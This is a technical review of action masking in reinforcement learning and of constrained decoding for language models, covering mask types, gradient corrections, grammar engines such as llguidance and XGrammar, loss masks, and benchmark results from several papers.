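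The generator mask is for zonotopes, symmetric shapes built by adding line segments together. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three segments. With the segments as columns of a matrix $G$, every allowed action is $c + G\beta$ for some list of numbers $\beta$ between −1 and 1, and the policy chooses $\beta$ instead of the action. If $\beta$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the action is also normally distributed, and the gradient for the mean is

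$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi'(a \mid s) = G^\top (G \Sigma G^\top)^{-1} (a - c - G\mu).$$

Every state needs the same number of segments, because that number sets the size of the network's output. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the program also has to clip $\beta$ to its range, but the formula doesn't include this clipping.

The distributional mask is the closest relative of the masked softmax. It cuts off the part of the distribution outside the allowed set and scales up the rest:

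$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int_{A(s)} \pi(b \mid s)\, db.$$

To sample from this distribution, the program starts at an allowed point, picks a random direction, draws a new point along the line in that direction, and repeats. *Excluding the Irrelevant* uses $N^3$ repetitions for $N$ action dimensions.

The correct gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z(s)$. The second term is hard to compute for zonotopes, so the 2024 experiments left it out. In the running example, suppose the agent draws 0.35, which is almost exactly the average of the truncated distribution. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is about +0.25, but without the second term it is −15. If the advantages are exact, the omission adds only noise, as with naive masking, but here the noise is far larger than the signal.

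In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) put the term back. They compute $Z$ and the entropy exactly for boxes, and approximate them for other convex shapes using a box just inside or just outside the shape. They tested PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), whose objective includes an entropy bonus. On two goal-reaching tasks with obstacles, both methods learned with the correction and struggled or failed without it. On a quadrotor, the uncorrected versions also stalled or failed, except for PPO with many-sided allowed sets, which did slightly better than the corrected versions. The outer box was the least accurate approximation in most of their numerical tests, yet it often gave the best returns. Stolz and colleagues suspect that slightly overestimating $Z$ avoids numerical problems when $Z$ is close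 to zero.

The paper also covers allowed sets made of separate boxes. If box $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the truncated probability and has entropy $H_i$, the total entropy is $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i + \sum_i w_i H_i$. The paper's formula omits the weights in the second sum.

### Drawing again until the action is allowed

A program can also sample the truncated distribution by drawing from the original policy until it gets an allowed action. This is called rejection sampling, and it works for allowed sets of any shape. In the running example, it takes about six draws on average. With six action dimensions, each with the same 16 per cent chance of success, it would take about 63,000 draws.

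Stolz and colleagues limit the computation by switching to the random-direction method after 100 failed draws. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) trains the policy to propose acceptable actions more often. In its version of the decision problem, a rejected action leaves the state unchanged and brings a penalty. In tests on simulated robots, communication networks and bike sharing, the method learned faster than earlier methods based on projection or learned mappings. It also solved fewer optimization problems, in most cases by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

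Learned mappings use a generative model to turn the policy's output into an allowed action. A correction is still needed. In the experiments of *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every algorithm projects actions that fall outside the allowed set back into it.

*CS-Pi* (2026) combines rejection and projection for policies that build an action by gradually removing noise. Rejection yields actions the policy might have chosen, but discards most draws when allowed actions are rare. Projection always yields an allowed action, but often one the policy would rarely produce. The combined method projects a disallowed draw, adds noise to the result and has the policy remove that noise, repeating this until a draw is allowed. The method adds more noise when the projection moves the action further.

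### Which action should the learner record?

After a correction, the agent can learn from the action it proposed or the one that was executed. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options: record the proposed action, record the proposed action with a penalty for the intervention, record the executed action, or record the penalized proposal and the executed action as two separate steps. In all four, the recorded next state is the one that followed the executed action.

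Recording the proposal is consistent, because the correction then counts as part of the environment. If $\psi(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the program substitutes action $b$, every disallowed proposal in state $s$ has the expected reward

$$\sum_{b \in A(s)} \psi(b \mid s)\, r(s,b),$$

and the transition probabilities average in the same way. The result is an ordinary MDP.

However, the agent has little reason to stop proposing disallowed actions. Suppose a safety mask in the ledge example forbids "ledge path" at Start and the program replaces it with "road". Both proposals now return 1, so the walker may keep proposing the ledge path. That does no harm while the correction is running, but if it were removed, one in ten walks along the ledge path would end in a fall. A penalty of 0.1 per intervention lowers the return for proposing the ledge path to 0.9, making "road" the better choice.

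Recording the executed action suits some algorithms better than others. PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns from actions its current policy has just drawn. Suppose the policy in the running example proposes 0.55 and the failsafe controller substitutes 0. If the program records the 0, the update treats it as a draw from the policy's bell curve, five standard deviations below the mean of 0.5. The gradient for the mean is then −50, compared with a gradient of size 10 for an action one standard deviation away, such as the 0.4 that projection would have substituted.

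Off-policy methods, such as DQN and SAC, learn from stored steps regardless of which policy produced them, so the executed action, with its reward and next state, is a valid training example. But the value estimates for disallowed actions get no training, so they can be too high or too low.

Krasowski and colleagues found that the difference can be large when an agent has to balance a pendulum upright. With projection, PPO with continuous actions averaged a reward of −1.14 after training on executed actions and −0.06 after training on proposed actions. TD3, an off-policy method, averaged −0.07 either way. They recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and using executed actions only with off-policy methods.

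With rescaling, the program should record the network's original output, because the rescaled action differs from it at almost every step, even when the original output was already allowed.

### When many proposals lead to the same action

Projection also causes a problem for methods that learn from the slope of a value estimate. In the running example, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4, so they lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

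TD3's policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. It improves by following the gradient of its critic, a second network that estimates $Q(s,a)$. If projection is part of the environment, a perfectly accurate critic is flat above 0.4, so the gradient there is zero. If projection is the last layer of the policy, the critic receives only allowed actions, but changing the proposal from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient is again zero. In both cases, a policy that proposes 0.9 has no gradient to follow, even if the best action is 0.1. With several action dimensions, the gradient disappears only in directions where changing the proposal doesn't change the executed action.

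In practice, critics are never perfectly accurate, and their errors can leave enough of a gradient to learn from. This helps only when projection is treated as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy-management task. With TD3, treating projection as part of the environment was clearly better on all but the pendulum, where results were similar. For A2C, an on-policy method whose critic estimates only state values, they prove that the two arrangements give identical updates.

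The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the executed action is 0.4 and the weight is 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing 0.9 but only 0.01 for proposing 0.5, which encourages the policy to move back towards the allowed range. When projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the lost gradient. Markgraf and colleagues instead add the distance directly to the policy's training loss, or train a second critic to predict future penalties. The better of these two fixes always matched or beat the version of TD3 that treats projection as part of the environment and adds a penalty, but including projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

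The ray mask largely avoids aliasing because it maps different proposals to different actions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it preserves some gradient in every direction almost everywhere, though the gradient is weaker along the line to the centre. However, the mask also changes actions that were already allowed.

Penalties don't always help. A2C did slightly worse with them on the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. One likely reason is that a policy whose actions vary randomly can't stay near the boundary without often crossing it and being penalized. *FAITH* (2026) trains an on-policy agent through a safety filter with no safety term in its reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training through a filter can reach the best safe policy if the filter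 prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible.

### Which method earns the most?

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three classes on the pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor that had to hover in place. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with both discrete and continuous actions, with ten random seeds for each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the agents without protection still committed some at the end of training.

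On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking when the program recorded the agent's proposed actions and applied no penalty. Adding a penalty improved both replacement and projection, and both then beat the average of the unprotected agents. Recording the executed actions instead helped projection but hurt replacement, which fits with replacement usually moving the action further from the agent's proposal.

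Replacement also had the lowest reported intervention rate, but comparing that rate with masking's means little. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps in which the program changed the action, while for masking it is based on the size of the allowed set. The masking results also apply only to the simple box mask, which did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadrotor.

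Better masks changed the ranking. *Excluding the Irrelevant* compared its three masks with random replacement, using PPO and ten seeds. In the reach-avoid task, the agent had to get past a circular obstacle to a goal. Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot, and in this test the combined power of its motors was limited. The table gives average returns after training.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | No mask | Replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
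|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

The masks performed much better than replacement on the reach-avoid task and Walker2D, and about as well on the quadrotors. From the first three tasks, the researchers suggest that masking has the advantage when the share of actions allowed is not too small. Walker2D is a counterexample because it had the smallest share and masking's largest advantage, although its allowed set is the same in every state.

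The ray mask's lead over the generator mask on Walker2D is less certain, because the standard deviations were 993 and 703. The generator policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. In early tests with 12 numbers, it did better than the ray mask. The agent without a mask scored almost nothing because its episodes ended as soon as it exceeded the power limit. With the limit removed, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all of PPO's actions would have broken the limit.

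In practice, the choice of method may depend on computation time. On Walker2D, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

The case against projection is weaker than it looked in the first benchmark. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing caused much of projection's trouble, and that penalties or extra loss terms often fixed it. Neither they nor Hung and colleagues tested replacement, so it is unclear whether well-tuned projection would beat replacement.

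## How are masks applied to language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, so it is a policy too. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the full action set is the vocabulary. Guidance AI's *llg go brrr*, which explains the open-source masking engine llguidance, gives typical vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The network computes a logit for each token, so a program can mask tokens as it masks moves in a game.

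Most token masks enforce a format. A program that reads a model's output may need valid JSON, a text format for structured data, and one missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable. In grammar-constrained decoding, the developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A parser tracks the text so far, and the mask allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid string. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives a definition which, in this report's notation, reads

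$$m(s,v) = 1 \iff \text{some string } y \text{ makes } s\,v\,y \text{ valid}$$

for an ordinary token $v$ after the text $s$. The mask allows the stop token, which ends the output, only if $s$ is already valid as it stands. If a model writing JSON has produced "[1", it can continue with a comma or a closing square bracket, but not with a closing curly bracket, and it can't stop.

If the mask is exact, every finished output is valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the result will make sense. A length limit can still cut the JSON off halfway. However, the model never runs out of allowed tokens, because vocabularies of this kind include every single byte as a token. If the text is complete, the model may stop, and if it isn't, at least one byte can continue it.

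### Computing the mask in time

Checking every token in the vocabulary separately at each step would be slow. The llguidance engine arranges the tokens in a tree, where tokens that begin with the same bytes share a branch, and checks one byte at a time. Guidance AI's example has twelve tokens (a, ab, an, and, ant, 1, 10, 103, 108, 1e, 1e1 and 1e2) and a grammar that accepts only strings of digits. The byte "a" fails, which rules out all five tokens that start with it. The tokens 1, 10, 103 and 108 pass. Then "1e" fails, which also rules out 1e1 and 1e2, so the program needs only six checks for the twelve tokens.

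The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU computes the logits, so masking adds almost no delay if the mask is ready before the logits. Guidance AI reports that this leaves 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token to compute the mask, and that the llguidance engine takes about 0.05 milliseconds on average on a demanding JSON benchmark. OpenAI had adopted llguidance for its Structured Outputs feature by May 2025.

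XGrammar, another engine, checks more tokens in advance. For each position in the grammar, it sorts tokens into those that are always allowed, those that are never allowed, and those whose validity depends on the earlier text. Only the last group needs checking during generation. *XGrammar* (2024) reports that masking takes less than 0.04 milliseconds per token for JSON. The preparation became a bottleneck once software agents began to receive a different set of tools with each request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation took more than a second with the old engine and about 10 milliseconds with its successor, which postpones much of the work and reuses parts of earlier grammars. With the new engine, complete tool-calling requests ran within 6 per cent of their speed without a mask.

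Measured speed depends heavily on the test. In the XGrammar-2 experiments, llguidance took about 0.25 milliseconds per token with one tool-calling format and more than 1 millisecond with another. That is 5 to 20 times the average its developers reported.

### Masking is not conditioning

A grammar mask guarantees valid output, but it changes how often each valid output appears. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Without a mask, the model would go on to produce valid output 1 per cent of the time after A and 90 per cent of the time after B. The mask allows both tokens because either can lead to valid output, so A keeps its probability of 0.9.

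The alternative is to let the model write without a mask and keep only the valid outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and 90 of those are valid. Only 9 of the 99 valid outputs start with A, so the probability of A given a valid output is about 0.09.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the conditional probability as

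$$Q(v \mid s) = \frac{P(v \mid s)\, c(sv)}{\sum_u P(u \mid s)\, c(su)},$$

where $c(sv)$ is the chance that the model, continuing freely from $sv$, ends up with valid text. Masking amounts to replacing every $c$ above zero with 1. A's chance of a valid ending could fall to one in a million and the mask would still leave its probability at 0.9.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without a grammar it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and all five-digit strings starting with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the mask forced it to write 00000. Only 30 per cent of the masked outputs ended in 1.

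An agent trained with its mask can learn from its rewards that A usually leads to bad outcomes. A language model that is masked only after training can't learn this, so the correction has to come from elsewhere. Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with $c = 1$, as masking implicitly does, and lowers the estimate after each sampled output based on how much probability the mask removed while generating it.

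Suppose that after A the only allowed token has a probability of 0.01 and completes the output. Once ASAp has sampled that output, its estimate of $c$ for A drops from 1 to 0.01. The estimate for B is still 1, so the probability of A on the next attempt is $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1)$, or about 0.08. Once ASAp has also explored B and found that $c$ for B is 0.9, the probability of A settles at the correct 0.09. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them with enough samples, though long outputs with many branches can require a great many samples.

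A remedy that takes less computation is to change the model's context before applying the mask. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens. In its method, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the formatted answer with the draft in context. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask removes less probability.

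Matching the model's own distribution does not always improve answers. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) compared two methods in *GrammarRL* that each draw ten masked samples from a small Llama model and choose among them using the same score. One also corrects for the masking bias. The correction raised accuracy scores from 0.430 to 0.442 on classifying abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 on finding names, but lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.302 on translating English into written sign-language notation.

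GrammarRL trains the model with the mask in place. It rewards outputs that have high probability under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average (on a 100-point scale) than the untrained ones with the same mask. The mask restricts sampling, but the update uses unmasked probabilities. Tuccio and colleagues argue that masked probabilities hide useful information, since a forced token has a masked probability of 1 even if its unmasked probability is low. Their update has no importance ratio, so it avoids the mismatch that combining masked sampling with unmasked probabilities causes in PPO. Their ablations do not test masked probabilities in the update, so they don't show whether this choice contributed to the gain.

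### Sampling masks in training

Developers often mask a model's less likely tokens even when they have no grammar to enforce. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of $p$. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $p = 0.9$, top-p sampling keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

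Unlike a grammar mask, this mask depends on the policy's own parameters and changes whenever they do, so the trainer needs the saved mask rather than a new one. Suppose the model sampled the second token and later updates raised the first token's probability to 0.92. A new top-p mask would keep only the first token and give the sampled one a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. With the saved mask, both policies choose from the same two tokens, and the ratio of their probabilities for the sampled token is well defined.

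*DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this practice "Keep Sampling Mask". Truncation helps training by preventing very unlikely tokens from becoming update targets. The developers found that combining top-p sampling with the saved mask kept the model's language consistent, but they give no figures for the effect.

### Masks on the loss

Language-model researchers also use "mask" for a loss mask, which determines which samples count in the update and does not restrict actions. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes PPO's clipping as a mask that multiplies each token's term in the objective by 0 or 1. A zero removes the learning signal from a token the model has already written, but the model can still write that token again.

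*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a loss mask for whole responses. The mask addresses differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates text and those computed by the software that trains the model. In models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can change the route, so a token with a probability of 0.9 during generation may get about 0.001 during training. The method compares the two sets of probabilities at every token and excludes the whole response from the loss if the difference exceeds a threshold at any token. In the paper's mathematics experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept training stable where PPO's clipping did not.

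Their guarantee of steady improvement assumes that the difference stays below the threshold in every context the model can reach. The paper acknowledges that the mask removes nothing in that case. The method also discards longer responses more often, because they are more likely to contain at least one offending token.

DeepSeek-V3.2's loss mask discards a response only if it scored below its group's average and the average difference over its tokens is too large. *CARM* (2026) tested whether better responses should be exempt, using its own measure of mismatch. Applying the mask to all responses gave 75.6 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 60.3 per cent when it was applied only to the worse ones.

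### A mask stated in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues' verbalized action masking puts the mask in the prompt, which gives a chess position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. The model writes its answer freely, and a program checks it. A move outside the list brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The program treats an answer it can't parse the same way.

The purpose is to make the model explore. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all the answers are identical. If no answer in a group is the chess engine Stockfish's top-rated move, the program takes the valid moves already tried off the list and prompts the model again. It repeats this until the model finds that move or the rounds run out. The mask therefore excludes legal and possibly good moves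 because the model has already tried them.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 separate puzzles. Both sizes solved more puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the 3-billion model with masking beat the 7-billion model without it. The comparison models used the same prompt format and checker but did not have moves removed between rounds, so the gain is evidence that repeated pruning helps, not that stating a mask in words does.

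With any finite penalty, a forbidden move remains possible and can even be the best choice. If every allowed move returned −5 and the penalty was 1, the best policy would break the rule. Only an infinite penalty prevents this whatever the rewards are. In the chess experiments, allowed moves score between 0 and 1, so any penalty is enough for the ideal policy. A network in training will still break the rule occasionally.

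Raising the penalty does little to change that under GRPO, which divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight breaks the rule and the other seven earn equal rewards, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. A very large penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between allowed moves. With a penalty of 100 and one violation in a group of eight, allowed moves scoring 1 and 0 would differ in advantage by only about 0.03. A developer who needs certainty can turn the list into a grammar and mask the tokens instead.

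### Tool names, arguments and effects

Language-model agents act by writing tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. XGrammar-2 handles these calls by changing the grammar during generation. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a tag naming a tool, such as a weather lookup. XGrammar-2 then switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments, and returns to ordinary text when the call is complete.

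Leaving a tool out of the engine's list may not stop the model from naming it. In the design that Li, Dong and colleagues describe, the engine accepts any text between calls, so a tag for an unlisted tool could pass as ordinary text. The program that reads the output then determines whether the tag has any effect. To prevent the model from writing the name at all, the grammar must also exclude it from the free text or require the model to choose from a fixed list of names.

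Even a strict mask on tool names doesn't restrict the arguments. An agent that may use "run_command" but not "delete_file" can still delete a file by passing the right instruction to "run_command". A grammar can restrict the arguments, for example to three particular commands or to file paths that start with a certain folder's name. But it can't check whether a path is a shortcut to somewhere else, whether an email address belongs to the intended recipient, or whether an account holds enough money for a payment.

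Those facts are outside the text, and some can change after the model writes the call but before the call runs. The program that executes the call should check them, and it can also block a forbidden tool whatever the model has written.

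## What does masking do for learning, and what if no exact mask is available?

Besides ruling out disallowed actions, a mask can determine whether an agent learns its task or almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón tested this in 2020 with agents that gathered resources in μRTS. A worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds per setting.

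Larger maps have many more invalid choices. The agent can usually command two units, and a randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4-by-4 map, but only 0.35 per cent on a 24-by-24 map. The table gives the average return at the end of training. For penalties, it shows the best of four settings (0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 per invalid action).

| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
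|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Naive masking | 59.6 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Best penalty | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training with the mask, testing without it | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The mask covered only two of the action's eight components, the unit to command and the target to attack. The agents had to learn from experience which values of the other six were valid. With even this partial mask, they earned their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. They reached a return of 40 after 9 per cent of the training time on the smallest map and 18 per cent on the largest.

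On the largest map, the penalized agents took 7,000 to 10,000 steps to earn their first reward, and they never learned to earn rewards regularly. With a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1, they had stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training but still harvested almost nothing. An agent can avoid invalid units without harvesting by selecting its own base at every step and giving it no order.

Naive masking, which leaves the mask out of the update, did nearly as well as standard masking on the largest map but needed 49 per cent of the training time to converge. On the smallest map it did better, because the agent learned to fetch extra resources from the far side of the map.

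Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents tested without their mask still do much better than agents trained with penalties. That holds on the three larger maps, but on the 4-by-4 map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 had a return of 40, compared with 33.5 for agents tested without their mask. With a penalty of 1, the return on that map was 0.

### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

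An agent wastes time if most of its choices are invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues identified a less obvious problem. When training lowers an action's score in states where the action is invalid, the score also tends to fall in states the agent has not reached yet, because a neural network uses largely the same weights in every state. The agent may need the action in some of those states.

This could happen in the ledge example, where "cross" is invalid at Start but is the only way forward at Ledge. Suppose the walker trains without a mask, receives a penalty each time it tries to cross at Start, and has not yet taken the ledge path. Each penalty makes "cross" less likely at Start and, through the shared weights, probably at Ledge too.

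Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for a simplified network. The network describes each state by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and computes the logit of action $a$ as $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $w_a$ is a list of weights for that action. All $n$ actions start with equal logits. The theorem has two conditions:

- The action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and is worth less there than the best valid action.
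- The features of the unvisited state $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, so that the quantity $\kappa$ below is positive at every update.

Each update then lowers the action's logit at $s^*$ by

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\, |A(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the advantage and the average runs over visited states. If $K$ is the sum of these reductions so far, the logit has fallen by $K$. The changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero, so the other logits rise on average, and the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. This gives

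$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

Suppose the feature lists for Start and Ledge each have length 1 and an overlap (dot product) of 0.8. If training at Start lowers the logit of "cross" by 2.5 there, it also lowers that action's logit by 2 at Ledge. With three actions, the probability of crossing at Ledge falls from 0.33 to at most $e^{-2}/3$, about 0.045. A mask prevents this in the simplified network because the masked logit for "cross" at Start has a gradient of zero.

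The paper's abstract describes the decay as exponential in the number of updates, but the bound is exponential in $K$, which may grow much more slowly. Each $\kappa$ includes the probability of the action in the visited states, and that probability also shrinks during training. In the simplest case, with one visited state and the plain policy gradient, $K$ grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates, so the bound falls as a power of that number.

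Zabounidis and colleagues measured large drops in the probability of some valid actions when agents trained without a mask. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, an agent can reach the next floor only by using "descend", which works only on a ladder leading down, after the player has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 (one in 43) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered only after the agent had visited ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a dungeon task called Corridor-5, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

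Craftax doesn't penalize invalid actions. They have no effect, but a wasted step is still worth less than a useful one, so an invalid action has a negative advantage and its logit falls.

An entropy bonus might seem to protect rare actions, since its upward pull grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. However, the lowest probability it guarantees is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

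where $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. One of the Craftax agents used $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Even with a largest reward of just 1, the guaranteed minimum would be $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is zero for practical purposes. The bonus also has no direct effect in states the agent has not visited. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore call it "reactive rather than preventive".

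Suppression seems to delay learning more than it limits the final result. After a billion steps in Craftax, the best of three network designs scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one. The simplest network had a larger gap, 30.4 with a mask and 26.9 without. In a smaller version of the game with 17 actions, the best network scored slightly higher without a mask (19.2 versus 18.9). In Corridor-5, that network reached a return of 1 after 63 per cent of training with a mask and 84 per cent without.

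These gaps are much smaller than the gap of 40 to 0.5 in μRTS. The μRTS agents trained for only 500,000 steps and had to find two valid squares among 576, while 5 to 8 of Craftax's 43 actions are typically valid. Suppression may partly explain why the penalized μRTS agents stopped making invalid choices without learning to harvest, but nobody measured suppression in μRTS.

### What a masked agent does not learn

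An agent that always has a mask doesn't need to learn which actions are valid. In Craftax, the masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 even in states where it was invalid, and the mask then set that probability to zero. The network also computed nearly the same features whether or not "descend" was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.

A simulator can list the valid actions exactly during training, but a physical robot that later runs the policy may have no such list. Zabounidis and colleagues so trained the network to predict the mask as well. They added one small classifier per action on top of the shared features and trained the classifiers using the true mask as labels. When the exact mask is unavailable, the agent allows an action if that action's classifier gives it a probability above 0.5 of being valid.

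An error matters more for some actions than others. If the classifier wrongly blocks an action the policy would choose half the time, the agent's behaviour changes completely, whereas blocking one it would choose once in a thousand steps makes almost no difference. The "KL-balanced" version of the training loss accounts for this by weighting each action by

$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi_{\text{exact}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\big|,$$

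where the two policies inside the bars use the exact and the predicted mask. The name comes from the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A simpler version, the focal loss, gives less weight to easy cases but treats all actions alike.

The table gives returns in Craftax for the best-scoring network. The agent trained without a mask doesn't need one after training, so its score is the same in both columns.

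| Training | Exact mask in use | Predicted mask in use |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal classifier | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

A return of −0.9 is about the lowest possible in Craftax. Each achievement adds at least 1 point and each lost health point subtracts 0.1, so the agent achieved nothing and lost nine health points. The KL-balanced classifier prevented this collapse with all three network designs.

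The classifiers were right about 99 per cent of the time, but with 43 actions and independent errors, a step would have a 35 per cent chance of at least one wrong entry in the mask. This is partly why it matters which actions the errors affect.

The other claimed benefit, that the classifier improves results even when the exact mask is available, has weaker support. The best-scoring network gained 7 per cent in Craftax. The other two networks scored slightly lower with the KL-balanced classifier than with the mask alone (38.1 against 38.3, and 28.7 against 30.4), but these differences were within the variation between seeds.

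Training with an exact mask also doesn't improve the final result if the agent later has to rely on predicted masks. The score of 43.2 is no better than the 43.9 from training without a mask. In a separate test, an agent trained with a classifier but no mask did as well under predicted masks as one trained with both. In this situation, the mask only speeds up early learning, and the method still requires the true mask during training.

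### Why was the collapse so much milder in 2020?

The masked μRTS agents kept 43 per cent of their return on the largest map when they lost their mask, while the masked Craftax agent lost all of its return. But Huang and Ontañón removed the mask and let the policy choose from the full list of actions, whereas the Craftax test replaced the exact mask with a predicted one, and the mask-only agent had never trained a classifier to produce it.

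Removing a mask leaves every useful action available. On the 24-by-24 map, the agent selected an invalid unit in about 150 of 200 steps, but the game discarded those choices and the agent tried again at the next step. It selected a valid unit in the remaining quarter of steps, roughly 70 times as often as a random choice would. A bad predicted mask gives some valid actions a probability of zero, so the agent can't select them by trying again. If the features barely change between states, an untrained classifier is also likely to block the same actions in almost every state.

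Wasted steps also did less harm in the μRTS task. The other player's units never moved, so the agent lost only time, whereas a Craftax player who does nothing can be killed by monsters. The 2020 mask covered only two of the eight components, so the agent had already learned to choose valid values for the other six.

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the masked network's failure to learn features that separate valid from invalid states. The network does fail to learn them, but the score of −0.9 also reflects the untrained classifier. Separating the two effects would require removing the Craftax mask and letting the policy choose from all 43 actions. The agent would probably waste many steps, because it often favours "descend" in the wrong places, but it might still achieve something.

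### When conditions change

A masked agent's lack of knowledge about validity may also matter when the environment changes. *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini et al., 2026) studies this in edge computing, where roadside servers process data for passing vehicles. The agent must assign each vehicle's task to a server with enough free capacity. The researchers trained one PPO agent with a mask and another with a fixed penalty for invalid assignments, with the same network and settings and five seeds each.

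The masked agent's reward levelled off at about 280 after 500,000 steps. The penalized agent took 900,000 steps to level off, at 240 to 250. Invalid choices made up as much as 65 per cent of its actions early on and about 3 per cent at the end, so part of the difference in reward comes from the penalties.

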